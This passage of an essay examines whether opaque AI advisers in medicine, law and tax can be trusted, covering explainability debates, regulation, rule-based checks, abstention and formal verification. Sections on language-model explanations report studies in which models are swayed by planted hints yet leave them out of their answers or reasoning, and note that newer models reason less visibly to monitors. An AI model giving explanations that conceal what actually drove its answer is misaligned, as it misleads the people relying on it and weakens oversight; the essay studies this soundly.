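*Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of slides, calls the uncorrected model good for health insurers but says it needs repair before doctors use it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to know how patients fare under the care they usually get, whereas a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs to know what would happen without that care.

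### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions when one that people can understand will do. She counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to follow or if its owner keeps it secret. She criticizes the common practice of building such a model and then building a second, simpler one to explain it.

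She denies that readable models have to be less accurate. She finds that simple and complex methods usually perform about equally well when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age and number of past crimes. COMPAS, a secret program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, needs more than 130 inputs, but three if-then rules based on age and past crimes are as accurate. The extra inputs also create opportunities for mistakes. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

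A model's readability can even improve its accuracy. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, where the choice of algorithm changed performance by at most 1%. Reading the models helped her team find faults in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from, and correcting these significantly improved the predictions.

Rudin argues that the second model, built to explain the black box, must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box on every case, people could use it instead. It can also predict the black box's output for the wrong reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts correlated with race, such as age and criminal history. If so, telling a defendant that the score was high because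 of race would be false, however well the simple model predicted COMPAS scores.

Part of Rudin's argument goes too far. She reasons that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, people cannot trust the explanations, and therefore cannot trust the black box. But excellent test results could give a hospital reason to trust a model even if the explanation of it is poor. Her evidence on accuracy comes mostly from tables of data, where it is convincing. Her advice to use readable models is good for a lender that scores applicants from twenty columns of figures, but nobody has built a readable model that can answer any health question a worried parent types. DXplain, one of the broadest expert systems still in use, could not accept ordinary text. Rudin wrote in 2018 that she had not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, but language models could not give useful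 medical or legal advice at that time.

### Whether tested accuracy is enough

The philosopher Alex John London replied to such arguments in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser although its mechanism is uncertain. These prescriptions were justified because patients who took the drugs did better. Medical theory is often incomplete or mistaken, so an explanation that sounds right can be a worse guide than a careful test. London therefore thinks it is a mistake to choose a less accurate model because doctors can explain it.

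Whether this reply covers the asthma error depends on what the test measures. A test of predictive accuracy would have missed the error, even with a separate score for patients with asthma, because the network predicted that few of them would die and few did. More records from the same hospitals would have confirmed the prediction, and raising the predicted risk to a safe level would have worsened the network's score.

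Aspirin and lithium passed trials that compared patients who took the drug with patients who did not. An equivalent trial of the pneumonia network would let it decide who goes home for a random half of the patients, then compare the deaths in both halves. London's argument supports using a model that has passed this kind of trial, but not one that has only predicted old records well. He would also restrict models to the tasks they have been tested on.

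Even a trial could miss the problem. Suppose 4,000 patients take part, half of them treated on the network's advice, and 100 in each half have asthma. Under ordinary care, 200 of the 2,000 patients die, including 2 with asthma. In the other half, the patients with asthma are sent home on the network's advice, and 8 of them die. Chance alone typically shifts each half's total by about 13 deaths, so nobody would notice six more. If the network's advice also saved 20 other patients, the trial would count in its favour. A researcher who thought to compare only the patients with asthma would find 8 deaths against 2, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 10% of the time.

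New drugs can also have such hidden harms, which is why doctors continue to report side effects after approval. London is right that medicine accepts this risk, but people could see the danger in the readable rule before any patient went home. Where a readable model is about as accurate as an opaque one, a hospital that chooses the opaque model loses this protection and gains very little.

### Trust in a reliable process

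Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argue in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021) that a doctor can be justified in believing a result if the process behind it reliably produces correct results, even if no one can follow that process. They call this position computational reliabilism. Evidence of reliability can come from checking the program against its design and known data, from testing its robustness, from its record of successes and failures, and from expert knowledge.

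Most of this evidence would have favoured the pneumonia network. Its predictions matched the data, small changes in blood pressure would probably not have altered them much, and it had no record of failure because no hospital had used it. Expert knowledge could have exposed the error, even without access to the network's weights. A doctor could have changed only the asthma entry in real patients' records and seen the predicted risk fall. With 46 facts per patient, a small team could check each fact this way, and a computer could test all 1,035 pairs of facts.

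Changing a network's inputs and observing its outputs is a fair substitute for reading its reasoning when it has a short list of inputs. This works much less well for a language model, which accepts any text, because testers have to think of the change that matters. In one case of suicidal thoughts, ChatGPT Health's crisis-line banner disappeared when researchers added normal laboratory results. They found this only because their study design happened to include those results.

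A language model is less likely to make the asthma error because it learned from text, with or without hospital records, and medical textbooks describe asthma as a danger. But a company could reintroduce this type of error by tuning its adviser on a misleading outcome, such as how few patients seek care elsewhere.

Durán and Jongsma also distinguish believing a result from acting on it. A reliable prediction does not settle whether a treatment suits what the patient wants, so the doctor still has to deliberate. To do so, the doctor needs to know at least what the model took into account. Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, which ignores how serious the current crime is. Judges have to allow for that separately, and Rudin suspects that many do not know this. Someone could tell them without knowing how COMPAS calculates its scores.

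### Whether a language model can explain itself

A language model will explain any answer in plain words, and many current models also write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Unlike MYCIN's rule trace, these texts are not records of the computation, so researchers have to test whether they describe it accurately.

The usual method is to plant a cause. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint very probably influenced it, and a faithful account should mention it. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports 10,506 such cases from open-weight reasoning models:

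| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer omits the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning omits the hint | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint's influence in 67% of cases, compared with 12% for someone who also read the reasoning. Patients and clients are mostly in the first group, because many commercial services show only the answer or a summary of the reasoning.

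The gap can be wider for individual models. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93.0% of its reasoning traces and in none of its answers. The figures were 97.8% and 5.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and 97.8% and 3.0% for Step-3.5-Flash. Every family of models in the study acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a drawback in an adviser, because people often mention what a relative thinks or which answer they hope to hear.

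These percentages do not carry over directly to consultations. The hints were artificial, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* counted acknowledgements by keyword, so reasoning that mentioned a hint but denied its influence could still count. An answer may also omit the hint just because the answer is short and nobody asked what had influenced it.

Unfaithful reasoning also occurs without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) cites work by Arcuschin and colleagues in which leading models could answer "Yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give reasoning to support each answer. The paper itself tests explanations with counterfactual experiments, which change something in the prompt and observe whether the answer changes. In a reasoning model, these experiments revealed many cases where the reasoning contained nothing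 false but left out an important part of the decision.

A doctor can run a small version of this experiment. If a chatbot recommends emergency care and cites a headache's sudden onset as the reason, the doctor can delete the word "sudden" and ask again several times. If the advice changes, the stated reason probably mattered. If it stays the same, the stated reason may have been false, or the other symptoms may have been enough on their own, as they often were under MYCIN's overlapping rules.

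An unfaithful explanation can still be a good argument. A doctor who reads that a drug is unsafe in pregnancy can check this even if it was not the model's actual reason for advising against the drug. But a model can write an equally fluent argument for a wrong answer. The physicians who used CORA often gave up a right answer when a citation seemed to support the wrong one.

### Looking inside the network

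Interpretability researchers try to learn what a network is doing from its internal activity, without relying on the model's own account. They have become less ambitious about explaining whole models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to aim mainly to understand a network's mechanisms fully, by breaking it into parts and describing how they interact. The team has since turned to work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model does not put into words. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

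One reason for the change is that written reasoning may be becoming less informative. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The strongest models may therefore leave the hint out of both texts more often than the open-weight models, which did so in 12% of cases.

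Some newer tools translate a network's internal activity into words. *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes the J++ lens, which estimates how small changes in the numbers at one layer would affect the model's output and uses these estimates to list the concepts present at that layer. It reveals intermediate steps in the model's reasoning more reliably than its predecessor, though Anthropic asks readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments shared at a lab meeting. In a medical case, such a tool might show that the model had considered meningitis before it recommended rest, but would not show why it dismissed that diagnosis.

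There is little evidence yet that interpretability tools help people predict what a model will do. *Would this change your answer?* found that they gave no improvement on Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, with reasoning switched on. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey considers them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The monitors check for misconduct by the model, not whether it had a good medical reason for choosing a drug.

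### What the FDA asks of medical software

American law treats medical advice software more leniently if a professional can check the basis of its recommendations, though it does not require the software to be readable. Under a 2016 law, such software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, support a health professional's decisions, and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying primarily on them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance last revised on January 29.

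To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that developers list the inputs the software needs and explain in plain language how they built and tested it. The explanation should cover the general method (which may be AI), the data behind it, and the results of clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected values for the individual patient. This advice applies however complex the software is and whether or not its workings are secret.

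The FDA's position is closer to London's than to Rudin's. The agency believes that doctors benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to a patient, but it does not ask developers to trace an answer through a network's weights. The information it does ask for could have exposed the asthma error. A doctor who read that the pneumonia network had learned from patients who received ordinary hospital care would have had reason to doubt its advice on whom to send home.

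The FDA also recognises automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, and expects it to be worse when a decision is urgent. The professional is also unlikely to have time to review anything, so the FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions meets the fourth condition. One of the FDA's examples of software it does not intend to regulate as a device suggests a particular antibiotic from a patient's symptoms and history. MYCIN did much the same job, but its advice on meningitis would probably be too urgent to meet the condition, even though its rules were readable. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) complains that the FDA still has not said when a decision is time-critical.

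Software that gives recommendations to patients cannot use this exemption, so the FDA counts it as a device, though it chooses not to enforce the rules for some low-risk products. Covington, a law firm, criticises the new guidance for not addressing tools for consumers, who are least able to review the basis of advice.

### The EU's duties and their dates

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk systems and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful. The organisation that used the system, rather than the company that built it, must provide the explanation.

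A bank could probably comply with the EU's AI Act without knowing how its network turned an applicant's income into a score, provided it could say what part the score played in its decision and what else it considered. Even that limited explanation would have helped many of the people whom Michigan's MiDAS wrongly accused of fraud. The Act can also apply to systems that follow written rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gave expert systems their own category in the list of systems that an assessment body may examine.

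The same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, largely because technical standards and national authorities were late.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated text, images and sound | August 2, 2026, or December 2, 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Explaining individual decisions (Article 86) | August 2, 2026 |
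| Duties for high-risk uses, such as employment and access to essential services | December 2, 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover | August 2, 2028 |

The date for Article 86 did not change, but the rules that classify a system as high-risk will not apply until December 2027, so it is unclear whether anyone can use the right before then. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin will have to comply only if their makers significantly change the design, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Whether an existing adviser built on a language model has to comply may depend on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

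Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* summarises the duties already in force, which also cover deepfakes and software that recognises emotions. None of them requires a chatbot to justify its advice. If a tenant asks a chatbot about an eviction notice and it recommends paying, the tenant has a right to know that the adviser is a machine, but not why it gave that advice.

### What lawyers owe their clients

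American lawyers have their own duties when they use AI, whatever rules apply to the software. In Formal Opinion 512 (July 2024), the American Bar Association's ethics committee explained how its model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, lawyers must reasonably understand what a tool can and cannot do, though they need not be experts in the technology. They must tell clients they are using it if the clients ask, or if its output will influence a significant decision, such as whether to settle after an AI assessment of the likely result.

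Before filing anything in court, a lawyer has to check the tool's analysis and citations and correct any errors. This is possible even when the tool is opaque, because a lawyer can read a judgment and decide whether it supports an argument without knowing how the software found it. A doctor who receives a risk score for one patient usually has no comparable document to read.

For other work, the committee lets the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all if an earlier test on a smaller set showed that the summaries were accurate. Here the committee accepts tested accuracy in place of an explanation, but how much assurance the test provides depends heavily on its size. Thirty correct summaries support an upper bound of only about 10% on the error rate, which would allow 50 bad summaries in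 500 contracts. If the tool misreads an unusual clause that appears in 1% of contracts, there is a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) that none of the thirty test contracts contains it.

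## Systems that combine networks with explicit rules and checks

A lawyer who looks up every citation is checking a network's work by hand, but engineers can build some of this control into the product. They can have a network read the case and leave the decision to written rules, make a conversation follow a list of required steps, have the system decline to answer when its confidence is low, or pass its output to a program that checks it. How well each of these works depends largely on how precisely people can define a right answer.

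### Rules that decide after a network has read the case

Somebody has to pick out a patient's findings by hand before the expert system DXplain can rank the diseases. Mass General Brigham's *Traditional Diagnostic Decision Support Systems Outperform Generative AI for Diagnosing Disease* proposes having a language model extract the findings from a doctor's notes instead. The press release mentions preliminary work but gives no results.

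*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) tested the same arrangement in tax law, using 100 invented cases from a dataset called SARA. The dataset covers nine sections of the US tax code that were edited to remove ambiguity. Its makers had translated these sections into Prolog, a programming language that works backward from a question much as MYCIN did. If a person also enters the facts of a case in Prolog, the program always calculates the right tax. Jurayj and colleagues instead had language models translate the facts, with five similar cases as examples, and compared the results with the models' own calculations. A case counted as unanswered if the program failed to run.

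| Method | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 48 | 52 | 0 | $533 |
| GPT-4.1 with written rules | 87 | 8 | 5 | $248 |
| GPT-5 alone | 76 | 24 | 0 | $299 |
| GPT-5 with written rules | 86 | 9 | 5 | $16 |
| GPT-5 with written rules, run twice, answers must agree | 84 | 6 | 10 | $29 |

The cost consists of any overpaid tax, a penalty of 20% on large underpayments, and $270 for each unanswered case, which is what the average American spends on filing. With the written rules, GPT-4.1 made one error fewer than GPT-5, but its errors cost about $2,900 each and GPT-5's about $25. One large mistake could account for most of that difference. Running GPT-5 twice removed three errors but raised the cost, because those errors had apparently cost nothing and every extra refusal cost $270. (The paper's discussion credits the $16 to the version with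 two runs, but its results list it for the single run.)

Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, changed the amounts and dates in SARA so that models could not rely on answers seen in training. With both the rules and the cases changed, GPT-5.2's accuracy at calculating tax fell from 73% to 62% when it worked alone, but only from 88% to 85% when it translated the facts for Prolog. The test somewhat favours Prolog, because the researchers calculated the new answers with the same rules.

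Using Prolog lowered accuracy on questions that needed no arithmetic, such as whether somebody counts as a dependant. GPT-5.1 got 92% of these right alone and 80% when it translated the facts into Prolog. Since the rules give the right answer when a person enters the facts, the extra errors must have come from the translation. If a model fails to record that a child lived with her father, he may wrongly lose a deduction, even though every step of the reasoning looks correct. To find the mistake, somebody has to compare the recorded facts with the original text.

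Somebody also has to write the rules. *Law And Order* (Han, Takashima and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US tax agency's Direct File software took more than two years and at least $16 million to build. The researchers had language models write tax software instead, with a small function for each box on a tax form. Their system ran the functions on completed returns, and when a box came out wrong, it had the model rewrite only that box's function. The researchers then tested the finished program on new returns written by accountants.

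GPT-6 got 66% of the returns right when it filled them in directly with the help of web search, while the program it wrote got 100% right. Judging by the percentages, the two scores come from slightly different sets, of about 50 and 40 returns. The first draft of GPT-6's program already got 95% right, so most of the gain came from writing a program at all. Claude Opus 5.5's repaired program got 85% right. A perfect score on 40 returns is compatible with an error rate of up to 7%, and the tests exercised only about 73% of the program's branches.

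Han and colleagues also used an AI tool to compare 50 of Opus 5.5's functions with a human-written version for every possible input. The tool proved 43 of them equivalent and found inputs on which the other seven differed. Six of the differences were Opus 5.5's errors, and the seventh was an error in the human version, which gave some widowed taxpayers $400,000 instead of $200,000. Opus 5.5's repaired programs had got about 98% of the boxes right on the test returns, so some of its six errors probably involve situations that were in none of those returns.

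A faulty rule affects everybody it applies to, as happened with Michigan's MiDAS. GPT-5.5's tax program for 2024 got 91% of the boxes right but only 35% of the returns, because a mistake in the line that calculates refunds made every return with a refund wrong. An engineer who finds such a fault can correct it for everybody at once.

Tax forms suit this method unusually well because officials have already turned the law into numbered boxes with instructions for ordinary people. The program can add up business expenses, but somebody still has to decide whether a trip was for business. Rules can also be missing. DXplain cannot suggest a disease it has no profile for, however well a language model reads the patient's notes.

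### Required steps in a pharmacy conversation

In the tax experiments, the model received all the facts at once. An adviser to the public has to ask for them, and a language model may fail to do so. *Medication counseling with large language models* (Sabel, Wingren and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that advises customers about emergency contraceptive pills. Finnish law requires pharmacies to give such advice, and the researchers divided the task into 35 goals and sub-goals, such as asking how long ago the customer had sex, checking for anything that would make a pill unsafe, and explaining the side effects.

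An earlier version followed a fixed chart of questions and was too rigid to be useful. The new version gives a language model a written specification that states, for each step, the goal, the risk from 1 to 5, how to tell whether the step succeeded, and what comes next. One copy of the model talks to the customer. A second turns the customer's words into the terms used in a table of allergies, diseases and medicines, and a third looks up which pills are safe.

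Translating a customer's words into the table's terms is difficult. A customer with Crohn's disease will probably not call it a "severe malabsorption disorder", as the table does, and asthma matters only if the customer takes certain drugs for it. When the model chose the terms without help, it sometimes picked the first of several similar entries, such as potato starch and corn starch. Sabel and colleagues therefore added a search tool that returns all the close matches, so that the model can prompt the customer to choose the one that applies.

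Sabel and colleagues report no error rates, so it is unclear how much the specification helps. They do report that the system could skip a step when the conversation departed from the specification. This is possible because the model is given the required steps as text and no separate program checks that it has completed them. Ordinary code could withhold any recommendation until every required answer was on record, which would prevent skipped questions but not misunderstood answers. In Google's symptom-checker experiment, a standard list of questions did about as well as questions the program chose. Fixed steps may therefore be more useful for ensuring that a critical question is asked than for improving the average diagnosis.

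### Answering only when confident

Even with all the relevant facts, a system may lack the legal authority it needs to answer a question. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested whether models detect when that authority is missing. The test used CaseHOLD, a set of 5,314 passages in which an American judge cites an earlier case. Each passage omits the judge's summary of what that case decided (its holding), and the model has to choose it from five options. Demir added the option "none of these" and, for 1,670 passages, replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case.

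Six ordinary language models chose a false holding in 38% to 86% of those passages. Jev, a decision model that gives a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%, but it also declined to answer 26% of the questions that had a right answer. Demir's published rates imply the following trade between coverage, which is the share of questions a system answers with a holding, and error:

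| System | Coverage | Share of those answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94% | 52% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 92% | 45% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 78% | 24% |
| Jev | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, only when a second model agrees | 56% to 65% | 14% to 17% |

A perfect system would make no errors and have 69% coverage, because the other 31% of questions had no right answer. Jev abstained most often, but its answers were less accurate than Gemini's.

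The last row shows what Demir calls an agreement gate. The system accepts Gemini's answer only if pplx-decider, a decision model from Perplexity, chooses the same one. This check adds about 1% to the cost of running Gemini. Wrong citations fell from 18.4% of all questions to 9.4%. Needless reviews, in which a person has to look at a question that had a right answer among the options, rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. When Gemini chose a wrong holding, pplx-decider chose the same one about half the time, so their errors were far from independent.

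Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on how much worse a wrong citation is than a needless review. Demir scores each system by

> cost = *k* × wrong citations + needless reviews

where *k* is the cost of a wrong citation relative to a review. If *k* is 1, Gemini alone scores 21.4 and the gate 22.1, so the gate is not worth the trouble. If *k* is 5, the scores are 95.0 and 59.7. The gate becomes the better choice once a wrong citation costs about 8% more than a review, which it surely does if the citation could reach a court.

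To reduce errors further, a firm can have a decision model estimate the probability that none of the options is right, and send the question to a person if that probability exceeds a threshold. With *k* at 10, the best policy for most pairs of models sent more than half of the questions to a person and cut wrong citations to about 2% or less.

These were mostly cheap models with little time to reason, so stronger ones may do better. Demir also points out that authority can be missing for other reasons, such as a higher court having overruled the case. The error rates also depend on the mix of questions, and would be higher at a firm where more than 31% of questions had no right answer among the options.

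### Proposals that a machine can check

Software can also check an answer after the network has produced it. It can easily look up whether a cited case exists, which would have exposed the six invented decisions in *Mata*. But of the 2,203 court matters in Charlotin's database on October 19, 2026, Demir counts 933 in which somebody cited a real authority for something it does not support. Catching those errors requires understanding the judgment, and when researchers used GPT-5 for this kind of check, most of its warnings were false alarms.

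A mechanical checker can do much better when people can write down exactly what counts as correct. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of work that used to take experts years. The libraries already had tests that feed them many inputs to see whether they crash. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal statements about every input of up to 64 megabytes, and Claude wrote the proofs.

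The proofs run to about 180 million lines, far more than anyone will read, but a program called Rocq checks every step against fixed rules and rejects any proof that contains an invalid one. People therefore don't need to read the proofs or understand how Claude found them. Unlike testing, which covers only a sample of inputs, a proof covers every permitted input. Even a four-byte input has more than four billion possible values. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier tests had missed and prepared fixes for them.

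The guarantee covers only the statement that was proved. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs apply to 239 particular ways of running the libraries, on a mathematical model of one type of processor and operating system. A program that never crashes can still give wrong results. To rule that out, somebody has to specify the right results. For one compression program in the Linux kernel, a published standard specifies them, and Claude proved that the program follows it.

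*log who watches the watchers* describes lean-zip, another compression program, which ten AI agents wrote and proved correct. It still had two bugs in places the proofs didn't cover. One was in a part that had no specification, and the other was in the software that runs the program. In *The proof is in the spec* (2026), Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, argue that writing the specification is now the bottleneck, because AI does much of the proving.

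That bottleneck is nearly impossible to get past in diagnosis. Tax law defines the right tax, so a program can calculate it from the facts. But whether a patient has meningitis depends on what is happening in the patient's body, and no proof can establish that from the notes alone. Software could prove that a recommendation follows from the recorded findings and a set of medical rules. MYCIN's conclusions already followed from its rules, though, and they could still be wrong if a finding was mistaken or a rule was missing.

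Some parts of medical advice do have a formal standard. A program can check that a dose is below the maximum for a child's weight, or that a drug is not on the patient's list of allergies. The look-ups in the pharmacy prototype are checks of this kind. Such checks can prevent serious harm, but a drug can pass all of them even if the patient does not have the disease it treats.

### When checked advice beats unaided work

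Where no mechanical check exists, a person has to do the checking, and this costs time. Suppose a lawyer needs three hours to write a memo without AI, at $200 an hour, and makes a serious error in 2% of memos. An AI tool drafts the memo for almost nothing but makes a serious error in 10% of drafts. The lawyer spends one hour checking each draft and catches a share *c* of the errors. If a missed error costs *L*, the average cost per memo is

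> unaided: $600 + 0.02 × *L*
>
> checked AI draft: $200 + 0.10 × (1 − *c*) × *L*

| | Missed error costs $20,000 | Missed error costs $200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | $1,000 | $4,600 |
| AI draft, unchecked | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| AI draft, check catches 50% | $1,200 | $10,200 |
| AI draft, check catches 65% | $900 | $7,200 |
| AI draft, check catches 85% | $500 | $3,200 |

At $20,000 per missed error, the checked draft is cheaper if the lawyer catches more than 60% of the errors. At $200,000, the lawyer has to catch more than 78%. As the stakes rise further, the time saved hardly matters, and the required share approaches 80%, where the checked draft contains as many errors as unaided work. When CORA's advice was wrong, the physicians who had the right answer kept it about 65% of the time. A lawyer who caught 65% of the errors would save money by using checked drafts for routine memos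 but lose money on important ones.

The example leaves out the cost of correcting the errors that the lawyer catches. Correcting them at $300 each would add at most $30 per memo. False alarms could add more, because the lawyer has to investigate each one.

Software that checks only whether citations exist would cost almost nothing, but it would have caught only about 3.4% of the bad citations in the test of Colombian law. If a firm relied on this check alone, its memos had the same mix of errors, and each missed error cost $20,000, the average cost would be about $1,930 per memo, nearly twice that of unaided work.
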